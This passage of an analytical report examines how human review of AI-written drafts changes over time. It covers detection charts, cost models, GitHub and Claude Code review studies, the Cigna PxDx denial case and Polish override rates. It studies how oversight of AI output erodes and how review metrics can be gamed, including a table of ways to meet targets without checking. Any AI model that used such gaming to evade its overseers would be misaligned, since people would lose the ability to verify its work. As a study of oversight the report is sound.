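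A simpler rule that raised an alarm at 26% would have gone off in week 3, but it would also go off four or five times a year even if nothing changed. The CUSUM chart has fewer false alarms but is slower. According to SigmaXL, which sells software for such charts, a chart with these settings takes an average of about ten periods to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation. Starting the sum at half the limit cuts this to about six if the shift is present from the beginning. With that starting value, a chart that detects shifts in both directions gives a false alarm about once in 430 periods.

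For one weekly chart, that is about eight years. A hospital that kept such a chart for each of 100 reviewers would get a false alarm roughly every four weeks, and might wrongly suspect a different reviewer each time. SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM* notes that a lower limit, with an *h* of 4 instead of 5, detects small shifts sooner but raises more false alarms. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* to half the size of the shift the hospital wants to detect, which detects that shift fastest for a given rate of false alarms.

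The baseline has to stay fixed. If the clinic recalculated it every month from recent data, a reviewer who skimmed one more draft in a hundred each month might never trigger an alarm, because each month would look normal compared with the last. An alarm shows only that the figure has changed, so the clinic still has to test the other possible explanations before concluding anything about the reviewers.

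### When less checking is reasonable

Like the shorter checks in Lijo's model, a real move to spot-checking may be a sensible response to rare errors. A check is worth its cost if

cost of the check < *e* × *d* × cost of a missed error

The quality expert W. Edwards Deming used a version of this rule for factories, with *d* at 100%. A company should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of a failure, and no parts otherwise. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of his examples. A television maker tested every circuit for $0.30, though only 0.015% were defective and each failure cost $30 to repair. The threshold was 1%, so the tests wasted almost $0.30 per circuit. In a department store, a check cost $0.25 and a mistake cost $500, so the threshold was 0.05%. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions,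 so checking every transaction was cheaper than checking none.

Checks can stop being worth their cost if they miss too many mistakes. If the store's checkers caught only 40% of mistakes, a $0.25 check would prevent an average loss of only $0.20. The store might then do better to improve the checks than to abandon them.

A reviewer of AI drafts usually chooses between a full check and a skim. If her time costs $2 a minute, a full check costs $3.67 more than a skim and raises *d* by 70 percentage points.

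| Drafts | *e* | A full check pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1% | $524 |
| Average | 5% | $105 |
| Risky | 20% | $26 |

If a missed error costs $300, the reviewer should fully check the risky drafts and skim the routine ones. Her reviews would then be shorter, her acceptance rate higher and the edit distance *d* lower than under full review, but neglect could produce the same changes.

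Deming's rule assumes that a later test catches every defective part, so a failure costs no more than a repair. Clinical notes have no such test, and the cost of a missed error has to include harm to patients. If one missed error in a thousand led to harm valued at $1 million, that would add $1,000 to the average cost of a missed error, and even routine drafts would need full checks.

The time AI saves also depends on how long checking takes. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool can be worth buying even under full review if checking is much faster than producing the work, as when software extracts fields from documents. In work that depends on judgement, checking can take nearly as long as deciding. An organisation that has already bought a tool for such work can save much time only by checking less, so the pressure to spot-check is probably greatest there.

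The reviewer and her employer may also face different costs. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides how thoroughly to verify AI output and has to redo the task if she finds an error. Finding an error therefore takes more of her time, while much of the benefit may go to someone else. If she bears only $20 of the $300 cost of a missed error, skimming even the risky drafts costs her less than reviewing them in full.

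### Complacency and the optimal checking rate

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a related argument about people who supervise automation. Nobody can watch every instrument all the time, so even a person who divides her attention perfectly will miss some signals. A missed signal therefore does not prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to establish how often the person should have checked and that she checked less often. In a passage from 2000, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they object that the label serves to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor system design may be at fault.

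Later definitions of complacency partly reflect Moray and Inagaki's criticism of counting missed or late detections as complacency. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, these definitions generally require both monitoring that is suboptimal or below a normative rate and a failure that results from it. Yet researchers have often counted missed or late detections as complacency anyway.

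*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the optimal way for people in a flight simulation to divide their attention and compared it with earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the optimum, but they improved over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. The model's optimal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under Deming's rule the decision to check at all can depend on reliability. Whether a reviewer counts as complacent or sensible could therefore depend on the model used.

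Some tasks arguably have a standard that needs no cost estimates, such as the readings necessary to verify a diagnosis in the Berlin experiments. But skipping one of those readings shows only that someone didn't verify the diagnosis fully, and Moray and Inagaki could still ask whether every diagnosis was worth verifying. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This is consistent with people moving their attention to where they think they need it, though they may judge the need badly.

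Reviewers are particularly prone to misjudge whether spot-checking is justified, because they learn about errors mainly from the ones they catch. Suppose *e* is 5% and a missed error costs $200, so full checks are worthwhile. A reviewer who checks everything catches errors in 4% of drafts. If she switches to random spot-checking with *s* at 30%, she catches them in 1.55%. If she still believes that she catches 80% of errors, she will estimate *e* at 1.9%, and at that rate full checks would be worthwhile only if a missed error cost more than $270. She would conclude that spot-checking was right, based on a low estimate that her own reduced checking had produced.

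Another reply is that the lowest average cost may be the wrong goal. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff work alongside an automated checker and lose skill without practice. In its illustration, a better checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. The cheapest choice for the organisation is then to stop routine practice, and when the checker first fails, the staff catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% if it had used the less informative checker. The organisation foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, so it isn't complacent in Moray and Inagaki's sense. But a hospital that did the same after promising a minimum standard of review would still break its promise. With the best checker, keeping detection at 50% or more during any failure would raise the organisation's costs by about 15%.

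SPC for Excel stresses that "no inspection" in Deming's rule still means inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's quality is stable. A reviewer who skims routine drafts could likewise fully check a small random sample of them. If she divided the errors she caught in the sample by the detection rate of a full check, her estimate of *e* would no longer fall just because she was checking fewer drafts.

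## What repeated measurements have found

Several research groups have measured the review of AI-written work at more than one point in time. Nearly all of them studied software, where GitHub keeps a dated history of every pull request. They found that reviewers approve agents' code more often than they used to and write fewer comments per line. But some also found longer reviews, more requests for revisions and fewer pull requests that nobody looks at. None of the groups planted errors in the work, so their results can't show directly whether the detection rate, *d*, has changed.

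### Approvals of agents' pull requests

*Habituation at the Gate* follows 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in the first seven months of 2025. They submitted 11,429 reviews, a median of 17 each. The study sorts the reviews into tenths by how many reviews of agents' work the reviewer had already done. The table shows how reviews in some of these tenths ended.

| Tenth of reviews | Approved | Requested changes | Only commented |
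|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27.9% | 11.2% | 60.9% |
| Third | 30.0% | 8.0% | 62.0% |
| Fifth | 33.3% | 6.2% | 60.5% |
| Seventh | 32.6% | 7.3% | 60.1% |
| Ninth | 38.6% | 6.9% | 54.5% |
| Tenth | 42.4% | 5.6% | 52.0% |

The approval rate here is a share of reviews, so it differs from the acceptance rate *A*, which is a share of drafts. If a reviewer comments twice on a pull request and then approves it, her approval rate is 33%, even though she approved the code. The rate can therefore rise when pull requests need fewer rounds of comments.

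The 14.5-point rise compares the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. When the study split the reviews into an earlier and a later half instead, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. This is consistent with the results by tenths, where the first five average about 29% and the last five about 37%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for 20%. The rise was clear only for GitHub Copilot, at 9.1 points, while the confidence intervals for Devin, Codex and Cursor include zero.

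Comments on specific lines fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The study treats this as a sign of declining effort, but the drop may largely be a by-product of the rise in approvals. If approvals never contained such comments and all other reviews averaged 1.40 at every level of experience, the rise in approvals alone would lower the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81. This is an extreme case, because some approvals do contain comments, but it nearly matches the observed drop. The two trends together are therefore weaker evidence of declining effort than two independent trends would be.

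Median review latency rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The study suggests that reviewers had longer queues, not that they read more slowly. A change in which agents' work people reviewed could also have contributed. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that accepted Copilot pull requests took 17.2 hours to review, compared with 3.9 hours for accepted human-written ones, while reviews of Codex pull requests were far quicker. If people reviewed more of Copilot's work as the year went on, latency would have risen even if they read the same way. That would not explain the rise in approvals, because Copilot's pull requests started with the lowest approval rate of the four agents.

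### The human-written control

The study also included 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories, to check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' work and 37.8% for human-written work. By June, the rate for human-written work had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' work was about ten points higher than that.

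This is good evidence against general leniency, which would have raised both rates. But about half of the 17-point swing comes from the fall in approvals of human-written work, which the study doesn't explain. Developers may have given agents more of the routine work and kept the difficult changes for themselves. Approvals would then rise for agents and fall for people even if reviewers applied the same standard throughout. The steady size of agents' pull requests is weak evidence against this explanation. The gap was even wider in July, but that month has only 207 reviews of human-written work.

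The control also can't show whether the agents' code improved, and the study had only two indirect tests of this. One estimated how each of 343 reviewers' approval varied with the number of reviews they had done and with the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for 46%. If better code were causing the rise, the date should matter more than experience, because updates to an agent reach new and experienced reviewers at the same time. This test is weak, though, because experience and date increase together.

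The other test uses people who reviewed several agents. Their approval of Codex, Copilot and Devin rose by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This suggests a change in the reviewers rather than in one agent, though it would also fit an improvement in all three agents.

Only a large improvement in quality could explain the whole trend. The share of reviews requesting changes fell by half, from 11.2% to 5.6%. If reviewers requested changes whenever they caught a serious fault and *d* stayed the same, such faults would have had to become half as common within seven months. Coding agents could have improved that much in 2025, but without a measure of quality, it is impossible to tell how much of the trend this explains.

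### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a single mid-sized software company over a longer period, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By the end of the study period, about 90% of pull requests had the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5 times.

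The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Substantive review, meaning at least one comment written by a person, fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at roughly 50%.

These shares don't show that the total amount of reviewing increased. The table applies them to 100 pull requests at the start and to the 310 that the company produced in the same length of time at the end. The results are approximate because the shares are rounded and their starting period may not exactly match that of the volume figures.

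| Review by a person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before. This fits the study's finding that the median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments each month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Individual reviewers apparently kept up their most detailed work but had a fixed capacity for it, so the additional code got a silent approval or no human review. The effect on the company's customers may be the same as if reviewers had cut back, since people examined a smaller share of the code those customers use, but retraining individual reviewers would not solve a capacity problem.

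The company's latency figures would have given a misleading picture of this change. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to completion at the peak in 2025, and this figure then fell in early 2026. For pull requests with substantive review, the figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell because the company sent fewer pull requests through substantive review.

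Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient towards work with the AI label. He et al. compared labelled and unlabelled pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, the labelled ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end. They were no less likely to get a human review, so coverage fell for all code, labelled or not.

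The extra comments are consistent with the fall in substantive review, because they come from comparing pull requests from the same month, which can't show a change over time. They also don't prove that reviewers examined AI-written code more closely, since developers may have used AI for harder changes that would have drawn more comments anyway.

### What flat reverts can show

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier change broke something. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than at the start, even though human review had declined. Developers also did not make a disproportionate number of bug fixes in the two weeks after their AI-labelled changes. He et al. interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

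That is a reasonable conclusion, because the revert rate would probably have risen if many more changes had broken the product within days. But reverts are not sensitive enough to show whether reviewers were missing more errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of changes contain a fault serious enough to require a revert, and that a substantive review catches half of these faults while a silent approval catches none.

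| | Substantive review of 39% | Substantive review of 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes that people miss | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Faulty changes left if automated review also catches 20% of the faults it sees | 3.9% | 3.7% |

Losing nearly half of the substantive reviews would raise the share of missed faults by only about a ninth, an increase that ordinary variation could hide. If the automated reviewers caught even a fifth of the faults in the code they reviewed, the share would fall slightly. Flat reverts are therefore compatible with a considerable decline in what people catch, and also with no decline in quality if the automated reviews made up the difference.

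The revert rate could also stay flat because the drafts improved. If the share of changes with a serious fault fell from 3% to 2% while *d* fell from 60% to 40%, faults would get through in 1.2% of changes both times.

Many faults never lead to a revert. A developer may fix a bug with a new change instead of undoing the old one, a security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may work well for now. The number of failures can also grow while the revert rate stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so customers would have experienced more reverted changes even though the rate fell.

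### More revisions after agents arrive

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that use the analytics platform Jellyfish, with data from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that developers opened 23% more pull requests after their firms adopted coding agents. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revisions.

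More revision requests suggest that reviewers are not rubber-stamping drafts, but they don't show that *d* rose or even held steady, because reviewers also find more errors when there are more to find. Suppose that agents double the share of faulty drafts from 5% to 10%, and that hurried reviewers now catch 50% of them instead of 80%. Reviewers would catch errors in 5% of all drafts, up from 4%, and so request more revisions. They would also miss errors in 5% of all drafts, up from 1%.

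Chen and Stratton treat the results as evidence of a bottleneck. In their model, AI affects the quantity and quality of the code developers write, and review limits how much of the extra code becomes finished software. They found no statistically significant rise in the number of issues that firms resolved after adopting agents, and their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also conclude that human bottlenecks absorb much of the gain from faster coding. A bottleneck puts pressure on reviewers to check less, but neither result shows that they checked less.

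### Fewer unreviewed pull requests

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* includes an analysis of 2,860 public repositories with work by both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than 50% of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human-written work, which stayed at around 14%.

These rates pool all pull requests, so a few large projects could strongly influence them. In fact, the median project left almost none of its agents' work unreviewed in any month. But the change extended beyond a handful of projects, as the share of repositories that merged every agent pull request without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The median time to merge an agent's pull request also rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

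Projects that skipped some reviews seem to have chosen which ones to skip. They left 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, but only 25% of bug fixes. The study suggests they judged the risk of each kind of change, which would make this a form of targeted spot-checking.

Whether review by a second person has become more or less common depends on how one classifies the person who started the agent. The study grouped merged pull requests by who took part in the review and averaged each group's share across projects.

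| People in the review | Agents' pull requests | Human-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agents' pull requests that had independent review depends on whether the agent or the person who started it counts as the author. If the agent is the author, that person is an independent reviewer, and the share is 65.5%, compared with 48.0% for human-written pull requests. If the agent is only a tool, that person was checking their own work, and the share drops to 25.4%. For finding errors, treating the agent as a tool seems more accurate when the person wrote detailed instructions, because they may overlook a mistake that follows from their own misunderstanding. Someone who gave the agent a one-line request and then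 read the code for the first time is more like an ordinary reviewer.

### Comments per line and silent approvals

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined AI research repositories from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. By then, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of the 2024 rate for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Yet people still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, as in 2024.

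The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code in 2026 as in 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments in both years, comments per line would have fallen to 35% of their earlier level. The comparison is rough because the comment rate pools all reviewed pull requests, while the growth in code is a median across contributors. But it suggests that much of the drop could come from the growth in code and not from reviewers writing less, as at the company that He and colleagues studied. Fewer comments per line is still a reason for concern if each line is as likely to be wrong as before, but if agents add long stretches of routine code, there may be less to comment on in each line.

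The group with no detected AI use is a poor control. The researchers could detect AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end, and they describe this as a minimum, so the other pull requests must include a good deal of AI-written code. The decline in both groups is therefore weak evidence that reviewers cut back on all code, not just AI-written code.

The analysis also shows how much a trend can depend on which repositories are sampled. Among accounts that submitted very large numbers of pull requests, human review fell from about 50% to below 30% in the full sample, but only to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout.

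Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing the same 41 public repositories in 2019, 2022 and 2026. It reports that silent approvals made up 56.6% of approvals in 2019, 50% in 2022 and 63.8% in 2026. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on code changes, so it has a commercial interest in showing that silent approvals are a problem.

Reviewsaur's main claim is that silent approvals barely changed before AI (−0.8 points) and then jumped by 8.4 points. Subtracting the yearly figures instead gives a fall of 6.6 points followed by a rise of 13.8. Both results could be correct if the figures are medians, because the median change across repositories can differ from the change in the median. But by the yearly figures, almost half of the later rise only reversed the earlier fall, and the years before AI look much less stable than Reviewsaur suggests.

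### Experienced users of Claude Code

Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users both approve automatically and interrupt more often than new users. Full automatic approval rises from roughly 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions, and interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns.

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A beginner who approves each action has little reason to interrupt, because she can stop a mistake at the approval prompt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. If so, checking would appear to decrease over time when measured by approvals and increase when measured by interruptions.

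The figures don't prove that individual users changed this way. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Casual users and people who quit the product can't have reached that number, and those who did may have been more willing to use automatic approval from the start. The product also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may come from people discovering that they could turn this off.

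Users may interrupt an agent more often without catching more errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. If that share were the same at all levels of experience, users would have made such interruptions in 1.6% of turns as beginners and 2.9% later on. The increase could reflect closer monitoring, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which it needs more help.

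Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent should need fewer interventions even if the staff watch it just as closely.

### Where the studies disagree

Many of the apparent contradictions arise because the studies measured different things.

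| Study | Work examined | What decreased | What increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Habituation at the Gate* | Reviews of agents' pull requests, January to July 2025 | Comments per review | Approvals, latency |
| He and colleagues | All pull requests at one company, 2024 to April 2026 | Shares with human review and with human comments | Pull requests per reviewer, automated review |
| Chen and Stratton | Code at 718 firms, 2021 to March 2026 | | Review time, revisions, comments |
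| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* | Agents' merged pull requests, May 2025 to February 2026 | Share without human review | Time to merge |
| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | AI research code, early 2024 to June 2026 | Comments per thousand lines | Code per contributor |
| Reviewsaur | 41 repositories in 2019, 2022 and 2026 | | Silent approvals |
| Anthropic | Claude Code sessions, late 2025 to early 2026 | | Automatic approval, interruptions |

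*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* presents its falling share of unreviewed work as the opposite of the trend in *Habituation at the Gate*, but *Habituation at the Gate* includes only pull requests that somebody reviewed, and the two periods overlap by less than three months. Both trends could also have occurred because projects began to review routine changes that they used to merge without review. The share of unreviewed work would then fall. Most of the additional reviews would be quick approvals with few comments, so approvals would rise and comments per review would drop, even though people were checking more of the agents' work.

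Human review increasingly came without comments, both in Reviewsaur's data and at the company that He and colleagues studied. Reviewsaur found that silent approvals rose as a share of approvals. At the company, silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests, but among pull requests that had any human review, the share without a human comment rose from about 56% to 69%.

The findings on comments are harder to reconcile. Chen and Stratton found more comments per review after agents arrived, whereas He and colleagues found that people commented on a smaller share of pull requests. Both could be true if reviewers wrote more about fewer changes. There is some sign of this at the company, where the average number of human comments on a developer's pull requests rose after June 2025. The estimated increase would take a developer from an average of one comment per pull request to about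 1.8. Some of those comments may have been instructions to an AI agent, as in the GitHub study by Duma and colleagues.

Findings differ on whether people keep reviewing once agents write much of the code. In public repositories, human review of agents' work rose until it matched the review of human-written work. At the company, human review fell to 68% of all pull requests. The difference probably comes from how each organised its work. The company had a target for output, automated reviewers on most pull requests and, towards the end, automatic approval for some of them. A volunteer who maintains a public project has no such target and may not know the person who sent the change. Although it is only one company, its experience is probably the better guide for employers that set similar targets.

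The findings also conflict on whether reviewers are more lenient towards AI-written code. By June 2025, the approval rate in *Habituation at the Gate* was about ten percentage points higher for agents' work than for human-written work. At the company, pull requests with the AI label were about as likely to be merged as others and drew slightly more comments. Reviewers there knew the colleagues who had submitted the labelled work, and most of the code eventually had the label, so the label may have given them little reason to treat a change differently.

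The most consistent finding is that review takes longer. Latency rose in *Habituation at the Gate*, time to merge rose in the public repositories, and review times rose at Chen and Stratton's firms. These measures include time spent waiting, so they are among the weakest indicators of how closely anyone read the code.

### Evidence outside software

Outside programming, there are far fewer repeated measurements of how people review AI drafts. Clinical notes would be the obvious place to make them, since the logs already exist, but O'Kane and colleagues found that even one-off measures of editing work are uncommon. One of the few figures they cite, an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, comes from a simulation.

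The larger studies of real notes mostly describe a single period. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* combines two months of notes into one editing figure. Comparing the two months could have shown only a large shift, because with about 480 notes in each, the share left unedited could differ by four percentage points by chance. Earlier work described in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians edited most notes before signing, especially the assessment and plan, but did not establish whether they edited less as they got used to the scribe.

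Two other clinical series come closer, but neither measures how people review drafts. In the New York portal study, staff used drafted replies more over time, which shows how often they started from a draft, not how carefully they read it. In the other series, clinicians responded faster to a blood pressure alert after two months, but the alert was a short, familiar message rather than a new text to check.

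Newsrooms, law firms and translation agencies also have people check AI drafts, but their editing histories are usually private. Anyone can download the review history of a public GitHub repository, which probably explains much of why more of the evidence comes from software. Those results may not carry over to other professions. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. If a programmer approves a change after a glance, a failed test may still reveal the fault, but a doctor can't check the dose in a clinical note by running a test.

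## When the measures are used to judge reviewers

The programmers in most of the GitHub studies had little reason to care how many comments they left or how long a pull request stayed open. An employee whose bonus depends on such numbers has a reason to improve them, and she can improve all of them without checking anything. Journalists, campaigners and lawyers have also used review times and override rates as evidence that nobody was really checking a computer's output. Some of these numbers are stronger evidence than others, but none fully supports the claims people have based on it.

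### Meeting a target without checking

| Target | Cheapest way to meet it |
|---|---|
| Change at least one draft in ten | Swap a word in every tenth draft |
| Spend at least a minute on each draft | Open the draft and answer email |
| Show enough active time | Move the mouse now and then |
| Comment on every pull request | Paste the same polite remark each time |
| Open the source of each claim | Click on the source and close it |
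| Reject at least 5% of drafts | Reject whichever drafts are easiest to send back |

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A reviewer who reads closely keeps the draft open longer and catches more errors, so long dwell times go with a higher detection rate, *d*, as long as reading is the main reason for them. If her manager sets a minimum of 60 seconds, a colleague who never reads can meet it by leaving the draft open while he makes coffee. Dwell times then rise, but they are only weakly related to *d*.

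Reviewers can just as easily inflate the upper limit on *d* from acceptance and error rates. In the earlier example, they changed 30 of 1,000 drafts and the limit was 30%. They could raise it to 100% by adding a comma to another 70 drafts, without catching any more errors.

A quota of rejections can also penalise careful work. Suppose a reviewer has to reject 5% of drafts when only 1% are faulty. Out of 200 drafts, a perfect reviewer would find the two faulty ones and then have to reject eight sound ones to reach ten. A colleague who rejected ten at random would also meet the quota, usually without catching either faulty draft.

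Some employees fake activity when employers measure it. Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people in 2024 over simulated keyboard activity, Bloomberg reported from regulatory filings. Documented cases of people faking reviews of AI drafts are harder to find, perhaps partly because a cosmetic edit made to satisfy a manager looks the same in a log as an edit that reflects the reviewer's own preference.

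Seeded errors are harder to game if the score also penalizes a reviewer for flagging sound drafts, because she then has to find the errors to score well.

### The 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The best-known dispute over review time concerns the American health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx system (for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the code for a test with the patient's diagnosis code. If the diagnosis isn't on Cigna's list for that test, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can sign a denial. PxDx is much simpler than a language model, but its proposed denial plays the same role as a model's draft.

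In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figure came from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked, according to ProPublica's follow-up. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50 cases, or 0.2 seconds each.

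If the average is right, doctors cannot have read more than a small share of these cases carefully. At 238 words a minute, a person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds. Some reviews could have been longer, but spending 30 seconds on each of just 4% of the cases would have used up all the recorded time.

The number of denials provides a rough check that doesn't depend on the 1.2-second figure. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A doctor who did nothing else for eight hours every weekday would have had just under ten seconds for each, still too little time to open and read a patient's file. This assumes that the spreadsheet counted denials, as former Cigna doctors told ProPublica it did. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

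Cigna's public defence mostly concerns the system's scale and purpose. It says it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients have received them, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines this way. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. These points are relevant to how much harm the system could do, but not to how long the medical directors spent on the claims it didn't pay automatically.

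In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna called the average review time of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but did not give its own figure. It said medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

Even if the 1.2-second figure is accurate, it does not show that the denials were wrong. If Cigna's policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who studied the claim for ten minutes might deny it too. Alan Muney, who led the team that developed the system, told ProPublica that it allowed Cigna to cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny.

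In ProPublica's main example, by contrast, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test and upheld the refusal on appeal, but an independent reviewer later found the test medically necessary. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* criticises the choice of this example, although its author has little doubt that Cigna also denies claims it should pay.

A single case can't provide an error rate, and appeals are a poor way to estimate one because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. The chair of a congressional committee pointed to Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, where policyholders appealed about one in five prior authorisation refusals and won about 80% of those appeals. But those refusals came from a different process, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. It would help to know how often medical directors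 refused to sign a proposed denial, but neither ProPublica nor Cigna's public statement gives that figure.

### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Three of the six plaintiffs can pursue a claim that Cigna breached its duties as administrator of their health plans, and two of them can also pursue one under California's unfair competition law. The court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits.

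The other three plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx because the court found no genuine dispute that the system had never handled their cases. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and Cigna had no such letters for these three. This argument is only as reliable as Cigna's record-keeping, but the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it.

The 1.2-second figure mattered less in the ruling than in the news coverage. The plaintiffs said their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors signed the denials. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". That reasoning would still apply if the doctors had spent ten seconds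 on each denial.

The court did mention the 1.2 seconds when it considered a California law that reserves such denials for licensed professionals, noting that doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm at that speed. But a court has to treat a complaint's factual allegations as true at this stage, so the ruling doesn't establish the figure. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph that contains the figure and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

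One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026 through a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for more time for a last company witness. Under their proposed schedule, the plaintiffs would ask on 29 October 2026 for permission to represent a wider class of patients, and arguments on that request would run until March 2027. Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, some of which may settle how long the doctors took, but the court had not decided whether the 1.2-second figure was accurate. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

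Goodhart's law is also relevant to Cigna, where medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, according to ProPublica. Cigna says its directors have no incentive to deny claims, and ProPublica says it never reported that they did. Even without a bonus, doctors who receive a monthly speed figure have reason to think speed matters to their employer.

### Override rates in Poland and Spain

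From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The software calculated a profile from 24 data points, and a clerk could accept or change it. Early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that clerks changed just under 1% of the profiles.

If 10% of the profiles were wrong, clerks corrected at most a tenth of those. But AlgorithmWatch does not report how many were wrong, so we can't tell from the override rate how many errors got through.

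The override rate is also a poor guide to what the clerks noticed. AlgorithmWatch reports that they mostly lacked time to consider the decisions in detail, and also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. A clerk with that fear might recognise a wrong profile and leave it alone. The upper limit therefore applies only to the errors that clerks corrected, and they may have noticed more. Acceptance did not mean approval either, since 44% of local job centres told the government that profiling was useless in their daily work.

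Clerks may sometimes have disagreed with the software without using the override button. They had to match people's answers to fixed options, such as 22 possible obstacles to finding work. A clerk who expected an unfair profile could have chosen a different option, and the software would have recorded an accepted result. AlgorithmWatch says that in some cases decisions might be adjusted to meet the unemployed person's expectations, though it doesn't say how.

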